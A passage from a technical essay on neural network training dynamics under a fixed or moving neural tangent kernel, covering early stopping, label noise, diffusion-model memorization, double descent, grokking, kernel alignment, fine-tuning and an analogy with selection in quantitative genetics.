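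We can test whether the order matters by changing it on purpose. Weighting the examples by a diagonal matrix W replaces the rates with the eigenvalues of KW. The total change at x is then −k(x) · W(KW)⁻¹r(0), where W cancels, so the final function is the same. Natural gradient descent, which fits all components at the same rate, also ends at this function, and so does gradient descent with steps large enough to fit the top component last. In all these cases the parameters move only along combinations of the gradients at the training points, and only one function that fits the data can be reached that way. Adam can move the parameters in other directions, so it may end at a different function even with a fixed kernel. That difference would not show that the order had mattered.

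The final function still varies between runs because of the term in brackets. Jacot and colleagues trained networks of width 50 and 1,000 on four points of a circle, with ten random initializations at each width. After 1,000 steps, the spread of the functions was close to the theoretical prediction, even at width 50.

The result is similar for cross-entropy on separable data, because the maximum-margin direction depends on neither the order of learning nor the starting function. In practice, though, training always stops before the classifier reaches that direction.

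### Stopping early

By time t, training has removed a fraction 1 − e^(−λ_i t) of the initial error in component i. For the three MNIST eigenvalues used earlier, 100 steps remove 99%, 10% and 7.5% of the error. Natural gradient descent would remove the same fraction of the error in all three components at any stopping time. Two methods with the same end point can therefore produce different models if both stop early.

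Early stopping resembles ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared length of the parameters and trains to convergence. With a penalty of strength 1/t, ridge regression fits a fraction λ_i/(λ_i + 1/t) of component i.

| λ_i t | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted by early stopping | 10% | 63% | 99.995% |
| Fitted by ridge regression | 9% | 50% | 91% |

Early stopping and ridge regression both hold back the components with small eigenvalues, but early stopping separates them more sharply from the rest. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) shows that stopping at time t is exactly equivalent to a ridge penalty of λ_i/(e^(λ_i t) − 1) on each component, where λ_i is the component's eigenvalue. This penalty is close to 1/t for small eigenvalues and almost zero for large ones. The paper also proves that, for any features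 and at every t, the expected error of gradient flow in estimating the true coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with penalty 1/t.

Whether it pays to stop early depends on what the slow components contain. Suppose that component i of the targets is a true value b_i plus noise of variance σ², and that the initial output is zero. The expected squared error relative to the true value is

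b_i² e^(−2λ_i t) + σ² (1 − e^(−λ_i t))²

The first term comes from signal the model has not yet fitted, and the second from noise it has already fitted. Their sum is smallest at t = ln(1 + b_i²/σ²)/λ_i, so each component has its own best stopping time, which is zero if the component contains only noise. A single stopping time works well for the whole model if the signal lies in components with large eigenvalues and the rest is mostly noise.

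### Clean labels before noisy ones

Wrong labels often have this structure. Suppose ten training images are so alike that the kernel, before division by n, is 0.9 between any two and 1 between an image and itself. Nine are labeled +1, and the tenth is mislabeled −1. After division by n, the shared component has eigenvalue 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01. The shared part of the labels is their mean, 0.8, so fitting the wrong label requires the slow components.

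The outputs start at zero. At t = 5 they are 0.80 on the nine correctly labelled images and 0.70 on the mislabelled one, so the network classifies all ten correctly. The output on the mislabelled image turns negative only at about t = 59 and ends at −1.

*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves a result of this kind for neural networks, under a particular model of the data and with a constant fraction of the labels corrupted. In the first few iterations, while the parameters are near their initial values, gradient descent fits the correct labels and essentially ignores the corrupted ones. To fit the corrupted labels, the parameters must move much further from their initial values, which takes many more iterations.

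Fitting a wrong label may do little harm to predictions elsewhere. In the example, the output for a new image with kernel value 0.9 to all ten training images ends at 0.79, so the wrong label has little effect on it. But the output for a new image with kernel value 0.95 to the mislabelled one falls from 0.74 at t = 5 to −0.10 at convergence. The network fits the wrong label with a narrow spike that affects only very similar inputs.

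In high dimensions, a new input is rarely that close to any training example. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the theory for ordinary regression with kernels that depend on inner products. The fully trained function splits into a smooth part, which predicts well, and spikes, which absorb the noise and have almost no effect at typical test points. The nonlinear part of the kernel acts like a ridge penalty, so the smooth part stays somewhat regularized even at convergence. Where this effect, known as benign overfitting, applies, there is less reason to stop training early.

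### Diffusion models

For diffusion models, the end point of training is clearly the wrong model. These models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. During training, the network is given noisy versions of the training images and learns to estimate the score, which is the direction that leads towards clean images. On a finite dataset, the function that exactly minimizes the training loss makes every generated image a copy of a training image. A model flexible enough to represent that function can produce new images only if training has not yet reached it.

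In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured how long memorization takes to begin in U-Nets, a standard image architecture, trained on small greyscale face images from the CelebA dataset. Image quality peaked after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the number n of training images. Copies of training images began to appear after about 300n steps, or 300,000 steps for 1,000 images. This delay still grew in proportion to n when every step used the full dataset, so that all models had seen each image equally often after the same number of steps. Repeated exposure therefore does not explain the delay.

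*First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) traces the two time scales to the kernel's spectrum. In its theory the network is infinitely wide, so the kernel is fixed. The training set has n images of d pixels each, with m noisy copies of every image at a single noise level. When n is much larger than d, two groups of eigenvalues govern what the network learns about the score. The table gives their sizes up to constant factors, for a kernel matrix not divided by the number of examples.

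| | Generalization group | Memorization group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of eigenvalues | d | d |
| Size of eigenvalues | nm/d | m |
| What the eigenvectors encode | position of each noisy image along the main directions of variation in the data | mainly the noise that distinguishes copies of the same image |
| Time to learn, in scaled units | 1 | n/d |

Using ten times as many images therefore delays memorization tenfold without slowing generalization. The second group exists only if m is greater than 1. With one noisy copy per image, the problem is ordinary regression with independent noise. Several copies of an image form a cluster of similar inputs with different targets, and telling them apart requires components with small eigenvalues.

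The same separation appears when there is enough data to learn more complicated structure. If n lies between d^k and d^(k+1), the generalization group splits into k subgroups, one for each polynomial degree p up to k. The model learns the degree-p part in a time of order d^(p−1). Memorization still takes a time of order n/d, longer than for any of these degrees.

Urfin and colleagues also used the correspondence between early stopping and ridge regression to calculate how the test error depends on the amount of data. They split the error into bias, the error of the average model over many possible training sets, and variance, the scatter around that average. With the best ridge penalty, the squared bias falls as (d/n)² and the variance as d/n. Without a penalty, which corresponds to training to convergence, the variance still falls but the bias doesn't, so more data cannot eliminate the test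 error.

Urfin and colleagues tested the theory on faces by computing the exact kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network. Its spectrum on noisy CelebA images had both groups of eigenvalues, the first growing in proportion to n and the second independent of n. But the first group contained about n eigenvalues, while the theory predicts d. The researchers suggest that natural images vary much more in some directions than in others, which the theory's clean separation does not capture.

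Using training sets of 256 to 3,072 images, they then kept only the r components with the largest eigenvalues, which approximates stopping at a certain time. Image quality improved at about the same r for every training set size n, but the r at which copying began grew in proportion to n. With 3,072 images, a small r gave blurry faces, and a larger r gave sharp faces that differed from the training images in gender, hairstyle and accessories. As r increased further, these faces gradually turned into training images, and with all components included, every example shown was a copy. With the smallest training sets, copying began before the images looked plausible, so no stopping time would have worked.

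This is the most direct evidence in the study that the slow components cause the copying, since the kernel is exactly fixed and only the set of components changes. However, the measured amount of copying is probably higher than in normal use, because the researchers started generation from the same noise they had added to the training images.

In a U-Net of ordinary width, trained on 256 images, the kernel changed during training, but the gap between the two groups persisted and sharpened. Over the same run, the fraction of generated images that were copies rose from 0 to 0.86. In a second run, Urfin and colleagues added a ridge penalty and kept its strength equal to the nth largest eigenvalue. With a fixed kernel, this penalty would prevent a component with a tenth of that eigenvalue from ever being more than 9% fitted. Over 10,000 steps, the penalized network produced no copies, whereas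 about half of the images generated without the penalty were copies. The penalty did not worsen test loss. It suppresses every component with a small eigenvalue, whatever the component encodes, so this is a weaker test of what those components do than the truncation experiment.

Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues, who studied the same problem independently, add a stage between generalization and memorization. In their analysis, n is proportional to d, and the training loss averages over all possible noise. The test error is lowest at a time of order d. At times that are larger powers of d, the training loss goes to zero, but away from the training images the network loses the structure it had learned and treats the data as pure noise. Copying begins only at times that exceed every power of d, so a model can overfit badly without copying. Urfin and colleagues likewise note that full memorization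 requires n to grow faster than any power of d, so their "memorization" group produces only partial memorization at the scales they analyse.

A diffusion model can generate images unusually close to its training set while its test loss is still falling. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) found this in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* by training the same network on two separate sets of images and comparing the results. Stopping at the lowest test loss may therefore be too late if the training images are private.

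### When the slow components carry signal

Noise isn't always in the slow components. If they contain much of the signal, the test error can fall, rise and then fall again. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and there are two components, a fast one with λ_1 = 1 and b_1² = 1, and a slow one with λ_2 = 0.001 and b_2² = 4. Adding the expected errors of both components gives this sequence:

| Time | 0 | 0.7 | 5.5 | 1,600 | ∞ |
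|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error relative to the true values | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The error reaches its first minimum when training has fitted about half of the fast component. After that, further fitting of this component captures mostly noise, and the error rises until learning the slow component begins to lower it. Stopping at the first minimum would give an error two and a half times the lowest on this path.

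In *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, Heckel and Yilmaz (2020) gave this explanation of what researchers call epoch-wise double descent, and proved it for linear regression with features of different scales. Their remedy is to adjust the step sizes so that the components learn at similar speeds. In the example, equal rates would leave one minimum and reduce the lowest error during training from 1.8 to 1.43. The final model would be the same, with an error of 2.0.

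*Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) gives a similar explanation for linear models, in which the peak occurs when the network is overfitting the features it has already learned and has not yet learned the others. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) tests the role of the slow features in a deep network by removing the smaller principal components of the CIFAR-10 training images before training a ResNet-18. The second descent disappeared, but the network also classified less well, as expected if those components were both slow to learn and informative. However, the network's own kernel could change, so the principal components of the images are only a rough guide to which components it learned slowly. Even a linear network can behave differently with two layers, because its kernel then changes during training. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in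 Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) identifies an additional cause of double descent in these networks that is absent with one layer.

The test error can also stay high long after the training error has vanished and then drop, a pattern called grokking. This can happen even with fixed features, though many explanations involve features that form late in training. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that grokking can occur in linear regression with more features than examples, trained by gradient descent with weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights.

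The mechanism involves the bracketed term in the end-point formula. Fitting the training data doesn't change the part of the weights that has no effect on any training output. Without weight decay, this part keeps its random initial value and distorts predictions on new inputs. With weight decay of strength β, it shrinks as e^(−βt). If β = 0.001, it takes about 700 units of time to halve, even if the model fits the training data within the first ten. Xu and colleagues proved that, for any target the features can represent, a small enough β can make the delay arbitrarily long. In their experiments, the delay in two-layer ReLU networks depended on the training settings in qualitatively the same way.

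Grokking does not require weight decay. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) lists several earlier examples with fixed features, including linear classifiers on data close to the limit of separability. Amir (2026), in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, proved that unequal learning rates alone can produce an arbitrarily long delay between low training loss and low test error. A slow component may account for very little of the training error but most of the test error, for example if the inputs that depend on it are rare in the training set but common in the test set.

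Amir also shows that test accuracy can jump while the test error hardly changes. Suppose one slow component determines the outputs on all test examples, and every margin starts at −0.5 and approaches 1. Each margin is then 1 − 1.5e^(−λt), so they all cross zero at t = 0.41/λ. Accuracy goes from 0% to 100% at that moment, although the outputs change smoothly. Such a jump alone is therefore not evidence that the network has formed a new feature.

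### When the data change

So far the training data have stayed the same throughout. If they change partway through, the order can affect the end point too. Training on the new data starts from the function f_s that the network had reached at the switch, so f_s takes the place of f_0 in the end-point formula:

f_∞(x) = f_s(x) + k(x) · K⁻¹(y − f_s(X))

Here X, y, k and K all refer to the new data. At an input x unrelated to the new data, so that k(x) = 0, the function keeps the value it had at the switch. At other inputs, it changes only as far as the corrections on the new data carry over to them.

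Suppose two inputs, A and B, each have kernel value 1 with themselves and 0.5 with each other. Both targets are 1 and both initial outputs are 0. Training on A alone until convergence brings the output at A to 1 and the output at B to 0.5. Training on B alone then raises the output at B by 0.5 and the output at A by 0.25, so the final outputs are 1.25 at A and 1 at B. With the same kernel and targets, the reverse order gives 1 at A and 1.25 at B, and training on both together gives 1 at each.

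This dependence fades if training returns to the old data. Each further round of training on A and then on B reduces the error at A by a factor of four, and the outputs at both inputs approach 1. Ordinary training is closer to this case because it repeatedly passes through the same dataset in small batches. Training on one dataset and then another, without going back, is closer to the earlier case, in which the order affects the final model.

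### Path dependence

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems behave as their designers intend, have debated how much the path of training matters. They call training path-dependent if small changes to the process can greatly affect how the final model behaves on new inputs. Path dependence affects whether it is useful to inspect a model halfway through training, when it may be simpler and easier to understand.

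At one extreme, mechanisms that form early persist and shape everything that comes later. The result of an honesty check halfway through training would then probably still hold at the end, and early interventions would last. But two laboratories with slightly different procedures could get models with different safety properties. At the other extreme, nearly every route leads to the same result, and researchers can predict which solution training will favour from a fixed rule, such as a preference for simple functions. Results would then carry over between laboratories, but late training could replace mechanisms that had passed an earlier check.

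Some argue that path dependence must be low because training results are so reproducible. Others respond that a deliberate intervention can lead to an outcome that random initialization would almost never produce. In one informal demonstration, a small ReLU network was trained on toy data for about 100 steps with an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero. The network kept an unusual decision boundary for at least 5,000 steps after the penalty was removed. Both sides can be right, because typical runs can be reproducible even if a deliberate intervention changes the outcome. A fixed kernel could produce this effect, because a penalty can move the weights in directions that the training data do not constrain, and nothing moves them back once the penalty ends.

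When the kernel is fixed, the error is squared, the data don't change and training converges, the order of learning has little effect on the final model. A closed-form rule determines the solution: of all the functions that the linearized network can represent and that fit the data, training ends at the one that requires the smallest change in the parameters. Yet the model can behave very differently midway through training than at the end. In the example with the mislabelled image, a check at t = 5 would show ten correct classifications and miss the error that appears at t = 59. A diffusion model can likewise pass a test for copying and fail it after further training.

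With a fixed kernel, a component stays fitted once training has fitted it, and the behaviour changes because slower components add to it. This differs somewhat from the worry in the debate that late training destroys what formed early. In principle, anyone who knows the kernel, the training data and the current function can calculate the end point at any time, and so can find the misclassification at t = 59 without training that far. If the data are going to change, the final model cannot be calculated without the new data, even with exact knowledge of the kernel.

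## How can a moving residual be told apart from a moving kernel?

Networks fit some components before others whether the kernel is fixed or changing, so the order of learning alone does not distinguish the two cases. Under squared error, three tests can show whether the kernel is fixed. Ordinary networks trained from scratch tend to fail these tests, and the evidence on fine-tuned language models is mixed.

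### Three tests

With a fixed kernel, component i of the residual is a_i e^(−λ_i t). It follows that:

- The logarithm of each component's residual falls at a constant rate, λ_i.
- Doubling the initial residual doubles the residual at every later time. Replacing the targets y with 2y − f_0, where f_0 is the initial output, doubles the residual without changing the starting weights.
- A linearized copy of the network, trained from the same start, follows the same path.

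A learning-rate schedule makes the log-residual lines curve even if the kernel is fixed. The doubling test still works, because both runs follow the same schedule. The comparison with a linearized copy is the most general test, since it also works for cross-entropy, where the other two can fail even with a fixed kernel.

The log-residual test also requires components that are eigenvectors of the kernel on the training points. In *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, Kalvankar (2026) held the kernel of an infinitely wide network fixed and trained on random points of a circle, where waves are only approximately eigenvectors. The waves' residuals followed the predicted exponentials early on but could deviate later, because once a component has almost vanished, small contributions from the others make up most of its residual. A late bend in a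 log-residual line is therefore weak evidence that the kernel has moved.

A cruder check uses the total training loss instead of individual components. With a fixed kernel and gradient flow, the training loss is a sum of decaying exponentials with positive coefficients, so its logarithm can only flatten over time. If the loss plateaus and then drops faster than before, either the kernel or the effective learning rate has changed. A fixed kernel can produce a staircase-shaped loss curve when time is plotted on a logarithmic scale, but in ordinary time the loss never falls faster than it did earlier.

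### Two weights

The smallest network with a moving kernel has two weights and computes f(x) = w_1 w_2 x. Train it on one example, x = 1, with target a, and let s = w_1 w_2 be its output. The derivatives of the output with respect to the weights are w_2 and w_1, so the kernel is w_1² + w_2². If the weights start equal and positive, they stay equal, and the kernel is 2s. Then

ds/dt = 2s(a − s)

s(t) = a / (1 + (a/s_0 − 1) e^(−2at))

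where s_0 is the initial output. This is an S-shaped curve. The output barely moves at first because the kernel is small, speeds up as the kernel grows, and levels off near the target. The linearized copy keeps the initial kernel, 2s_0, and approaches the target along a plain exponential. The table shows both for a = 1 and s_0 = 0.01.

| Time | Network output | Network's kernel | Output of linearized copy |
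|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.61 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 0.09 |

The network fails all three tests. The decay rate of its log-residual equals the kernel, which grows a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 2. By t = 2, the linearized copy has a much larger residual than the network. In the doubling test, raising the target to 1.99 doubles the initial residual, but the residual at t = 2 is 0.13, about a fifth of the 0.64 for the original target. This happens because the larger error made the kernel grow faster.

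The same network is lazy if both weights start at 10 and the target is 101. The output only has to move from 100 to 101, so the kernel only grows from 200 to 202, and the output approaches the target almost exactly exponentially.

Two such networks side by side compute f(x) = w_1 w_2 x_1 + w_3 w_4 x_2. The training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with targets 1 and 0.5, and the loss is summed over the two examples. Both products start at 0.01, so the initial kernel is 0.02 times the identity matrix. If this kernel is held fixed, both components learn at the same rate, and the linearized copy gets halfway to both targets at about t = 34. The real network gets halfway to the larger target at t = 2.3 and to the smaller one at t = 3.9.

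This order comes entirely from the movement of the kernel, and swapping the targets swaps it. With a fixed kernel, changing the targets changes the residual shares but not the rates, which is why Cao and colleagues could enlarge the high-degree parts of their target without changing the order of learning. Rerunning training with differently sized target components is therefore an easy way to look for a moving kernel.

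### A faster clock or a different order

A kernel can change in scale, in shape or in both. If only its scale changes, K(t) = c(t) K_0 for some number c(t), and the solution is

r(t) = e^(−K_0 τ) r(0), with τ = ∫ c dt

If only the kernel's overall scale changes during training, the network passes through the same functions in the same order as it would with the initial kernel, but at a different speed. Plotting the log-residual of one component against that of another removes the dependence on speed. The plot is a straight line if only the scale has changed, and it bends if the eigenvalues change relative to one another. If the eigenvectors rotate, the kernel's shape also changes, and error leaks from one component into another.

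In the single two-weight network, the kernel on the training set is one number, so only its scale can change. In the pair of networks, the ratio of the kernel's eigenvalues rises from 1 to about 6 and then settles at 2, so the kernel changes shape.

Jacot and colleagues fitted the function x_1 x_2 and plotted the kernel between one fixed point and the rest of a circle, for ten initializations each at widths 500 and 10,000. The kernel grew at width 500 but hardly at all at width 10,000. This growth looks like a change of scale, but the plot shows only one row of the kernel, so it can't rule out a change of shape as well.

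Shan and Bordelon (2021), in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, directly separated the effects of a moving residual and a moving kernel. They trained networks with 500 units per hidden layer to tell odd from even MNIST digits and compared the loss with two simulations. One used the initial kernel, and the other used the initial kernel scaled up to the size of the final one, which favored the simulation by applying the full growth from the first step. The real network outperformed both, so its kernel must have changed shape in a way that helped.

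### Kernels that turn towards the target

The change of shape that researchers report most often is kernel alignment. Its usual measure is

A = yᵀK y / (‖K‖_F ‖y‖²)

This is what Lim and colleagues call availability, applied to the true targets. Multiplying K by a constant leaves A unchanged, so a rise in A means that K has changed shape. In Shan and Bordelon's experiment, A rose substantially and then levelled off.

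To see why alignment might speed up training, they analysed a model whose features change in whatever direction lowers the next step's loss fastest. If the initial output is zero, its final kernel is

K_∞ = K_0 + γ y yᵀ

where γ sets how quickly the features change. The added term strengthens the kernel along the target and nowhere else. Since the model is built to speed up training, it shows that alignment is useful for this purpose, and not why gradient descent produces it. For that, Shan and Bordelon turned to deep linear networks, where alignment follows from gradient descent itself and is stronger in deeper networks.

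Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, found much the same pattern in image networks. They relabelled CIFAR-10 images with the sign of one eigenfunction of the initial kernel and trained a network on the new labels. When they used the 500th eigenfunction, the kernel's alignment with it grew far more than with any other leading eigenfunction. The other alignments also grew, because the whole kernel got larger and the alignment measure does not divide by the kernel's size, but the order of those alignments hardly changed.

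They also trained linearized copies of the networks. Both the copies and the real networks were less accurate on eigenfunctions with smaller eigenvalues, and the real networks took longer to fit them. But their performance differed greatly. The linearized copies did better on the eigenfunction tasks, while the real networks did better when the labels came from a flat boundary through the input space. A network can therefore have the learning order that its initial kernel predicts and still follow a different path.

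One experiment traced part of this difference to the kernel. A ResNet-18 learned the 400th eigenfunction much faster than its linearized copy. A linear model that used the ResNet's final kernel was also fast, so the changed kernel accounts for the speed. But this model's test accuracy was about the same as the ResNet's and much lower than that of the linear model with the initial kernel. The kernel had adapted to the training labels within a few iterations, but this adaptation did not carry over to new images.

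### Alignment before the loss falls

The kernel can also change shape while the loss is still flat. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, call this silent alignment. This effect requires small initial weights and whitened inputs, which vary equally in every direction.

Their simplest case is a two-layer linear network learning a linear function along the unit vector β. Early in training, its kernel becomes proportional to

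x·x' + (β·x)(β·x')

so it is twice as strong along β as in any other direction. This takes a time of order 1/s, where s is now the size of the target function. The loss begins to fall only at a time of order (1/s) ln(s/σ²), where σ sets the size of the initial weights. Making σ smaller delays the fall in the loss without delaying the alignment. After that, the kernel changes only in scale, as in the two-weight network.

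Atanasov and colleagues found the same sequence in a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened images of the digits 0 and 1. Alignment had settled by about t = 50, before the loss and the kernel's scale began to change at about t = 300. Kernel regression with the final kernel, but not the initial one, reproduced the network's predictions on test images.

Someone who starts measuring the kernel when the loss begins to fall would see only its scale change and might conclude that its shape had never changed. For the same reason, a good match between the trained network and kernel regression shows a fixed kernel only if the regression uses the initial kernel. The linearized-copy test avoids this mistake if the copy starts from the initial weights. When the data are not whitened, the kernel's eigenvectors must keep changing while the loss falls, so the two phases overlap.

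### Does the kernel settle down?

In 2020, Fort and colleagues proposed that training has a short nonlinear phase followed by a lazy one. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, re-examined the later phase in standard image classifiers. They measured the distance between the kernels at two moments as

S = 1 − Tr(K K') / (‖K‖_F ‖K'‖_F)

which ignores scale. For about the first 2,000 iterations the kernel changed quickly. After that, the distance from any reference kernel rose for a while and then stayed constant, as if the kernel were moving about inside a narrow cone.

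Small random fluctuations around a fixed kernel could give similar distances, so these measurements alone do not show that the later movement matters. In a second, more informative experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained the network normally up to some iteration, then switched to linearized training until iteration 10,000. Even after iteration 2,000, switching later gave better test accuracy, whereas the timing would have made no difference if this phase were truly lazy. The pattern is not universal, since they also include a case in which the kernel kept evolving and no separate phases appeared.

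### Frozen and evolving kernels on the circle

Kalvankar's thesis compares training with the kernel frozen at its initial value to training with the kernel free to evolve, in a setting where the theory is explicit. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units with biases, and the target is a sum of waves with frequencies 0 to 6. Kalvankar ran each kind of training once at each of four widths.

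| Width | Lower final loss | Growth of the kernel at frequencies 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | Evolving, clearly | Large |
| 256 | Evolving, clearly | Smaller |
| 512 | Evolving, slightly | Smaller still |
| 1,024 | Frozen | Slight |

Both kinds of run learned low frequencies first at every width, so a plot of the learning order would not tell them apart, but the rates differed. The evolving kernel grew strongest at the lowest frequencies, which already had the largest eigenvalues, so its movement reinforced spectral bias. Its eigenvectors moved further from pure waves at several higher frequencies and no closer at the others.

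Alignment with the target might explain this growth, because the target's low-frequency waves had the largest amplitudes. Kalvankar tested this with two more targets, one with equal amplitudes and one with the largest amplitudes at high frequencies. The kernel's low-frequency strength grew for all three targets, and it grew least for the original one. It therefore seems unlikely that the kernel simply strengthens whatever is largest in the target. Kalvankar suggests that the constant and the first frequency are favoured because the biases and the input coordinates represent them directly. A target that contains neither would test this, but the thesis does not include one.

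### Is fine-tuning lazy?

Fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a new task, might keep the kernel nearly fixed, since the model often needs to change only a little. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this on 14 language tasks in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. Fine-tuning often behaved like training with a fixed kernel when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word, which is close to what the model had already learned to do. Later work has tried to identify when it does not.

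In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) added a penalty that pulls the weights towards their pretrained values. For squared error, they proved a limit on how far the fine-tuned model can drift from its linearized copy. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, using LoRA, which trains only small additions to selected weight matrices. The table gives their results on a sentiment task at one point in training.

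| Strength of penalty | Distance moved by weights | Gap between outputs of model and linearized copy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

In fine-tuning, a penalty of 10 cut the distance the weights moved by 87% but cut the gap between the model and its linear approximation by only 18%. A penalty of 0.1 made the gap larger than it was with no penalty. These results support a weaker claim than Rahimi Afzal and colleagues' conclusion that the penalty brings fine-tuning closer to its linear approximation with little loss of accuracy. Weights that stay close to their starting values are therefore poor evidence that a model is following its linear approximation.

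*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel of a large language model changes in size during fine-tuning but hardly in shape. Its cosine similarity to the initial kernel, which is 1 − S in the notation above, can exceed 0.99. But this measure mostly reflects the largest eigenvalues, so it can miss large changes in the slow components, which are the ones that matter late in training. For example, multiplying the smallest of the three MNIST eigenvalues used earlier by five still gives a cosine similarity of 0.998, although component 3 then learns more than three times as fast as component 2 instead of more slowly.

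The learning rate may also determine whether fine-tuning is lazy. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) models fine-tuning with diagonal linear networks, which resemble many copies of the two-weight network above, side by side. Small learning rates keep the model close to its pretrained features while it fits the new task. Large learning rates make it learn new features, and this happens more readily if the loss is sharply curved where fine-tuning begins.

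When the kernel stays nearly fixed, the theory of the earlier sections also applies to pretrained models. Sun and Raskutti (2026) make this extension in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* to explain why fine-tuning usually needs only a few passes through the data. In their analysis, how quickly performance improves with more data depends on how steeply the kernel's eigenvalues decay.

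### Can a model with a fixed kernel learn features?

A common objection to fixed-kernel theory is that it leaves out feature learning, the most important thing networks do. The forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* argues that in the infinite-width limit, the function each hidden unit computes does not change during training, so a unit can detect curves, grammar or cats only if it did so at initialization. The post also argues that without new features, there is no useful transfer between tasks.

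The argument is based on *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, which illustrates it with word embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent words. The embeddings of American cities and states are essentially random in the fixed-kernel limit, but cities separate from states in an infinite-width limit that allows features to change.

*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* trains networks to judge whether two inputs are the same or different.

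The solution this 2025 paper describes needs hidden units whose weights for the two inputs are parallel or opposite. A lazy network cannot rearrange its weights to form such units, so it has to rely on statistical regularities. It therefore needs far more training data, and the gap grows as the inputs get larger. Networks whose features can change reach the best possible accuracy given enough varied examples.

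A critic commented on the post that a feature need not be a single unit. Interpretability researchers often study weighted sums of many units, and some of these sums change during training. In a layer of N units, each activation changes by about 1/√N. If the weights have size 1/√N and their signs match those of the changes, the sum changes by about N × (1/√N) × (1/√N) = 1, however large N is. With random signs, the changes mostly cancel. The post's author accepted that such sums exist but expected almost all others to stay fixed. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) develops a similar reply. It defines features for the lazy regime that evolve during training and capture correlations between data points.

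The critic also pointed out that training on a new task starts from the function learned on the previous one, which can affect the final model, as it does when the data change partway through training. The author conceded this and revised the claim to say that a fixed kernel allows the least transfer possible. Flipping the sign of every label in the new task doesn't change the values carried over, so a starting point that helps with one version of the task hurts with the other.

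The objection holds for individual hidden units, but it doesn't apply to the shift in emphasis. A model with a fixed kernel can fit one component after another without learning any new features, so staged learning is not evidence of feature learning.

The objection also doesn't rule out a nearly fixed kernel during fine-tuning, because a kernel computed after pretraining already reflects whatever features pretraining produced. Quintin, who reviewed several of these papers for alignment researchers, expects the kernels of pretrained language models to make semantically meaningful behaviours easier to learn, and suggests studying these kernels for that reason. In Quintin's view, the hard part is connecting a kernel's eigenfunctions with behaviours such as deception.

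## Is a fixed kernel the same thing as a fixed selection pressure?

A fixed kernel does not give a fixed selection pressure as evolutionary biologists use the term, to mean the push on a population at a given moment. The kernel fixes how strongly training responds to each unit of error, but the push changes as the errors shrink. People who discuss neural networks often use "selection pressure" more loosely, for whatever training favours, and in some of those senses the pressure does stay constant.

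### Rule, rate and push

Three different things could count as the pressure:

- The rule is the loss together with the update law, for example squared error with gradient flow.
- The rate is the speed at which training moves component i per unit of error, which is its eigenvalue λ_i.
- The push is the actual movement of the outputs at a given moment, −K r. Its part along component i has size λ_i |ρ_i|.

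The rule is constant for any network trained by gradient flow on a fixed loss function, no matter how narrow the network is or how much its features change. A fixed kernel also makes the rates constant. In the two-weight network of the previous section, the rule never changed, but the rate rose from 0.02 to 2 as the kernel grew.

The push changes in both cases. The table shows it for the three MNIST components, each starting with one unit of error.

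| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate, at all times | 0.0457 | 0.00108 | 0.00078 |
| Push at the start | 0.0457 | 0.00108 | 0.00078 |
| Push after 100 steps | 0.0005 | 0.0010 | 0.0007 |

Component 1 gets by far the largest push at the start and the smallest after 100 steps. With squared error and a fixed kernel, the push along a component can only shrink. In the two-weight network, the push grows from 0.02 to 0.5 before it shrinks, because the kernel initially grows faster than the error shrinks.

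Even with a fixed kernel, the output at a single point can change direction during training. In the earlier example with points A and B, the output at B falls until t = ln 3 and rises afterwards.

### Constant selection and a fixed optimum

Quantitative genetics, the study of traits such as height that depend on many genes, has an equation of the same form. Let z̄ be the list of a population's average traits, for example the length and depth of a bird's beak. Lande's equation gives the change in these averages over one generation:

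Δz̄ = G β

*Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures* (Watanabe, 2023) defines the selection gradient, β, as the direct effect of each trait on relative fitness, estimated by regression. The genetic covariance matrix, G, measures how much heritable variation each trait has and how much the traits vary together.

The selection gradient depends on where the population is. *Analytical results for directional and quadratic selection gradients for log‐linear models* gives the formula for a common model, in which fitness falls off in a bell shape around an optimum z*:

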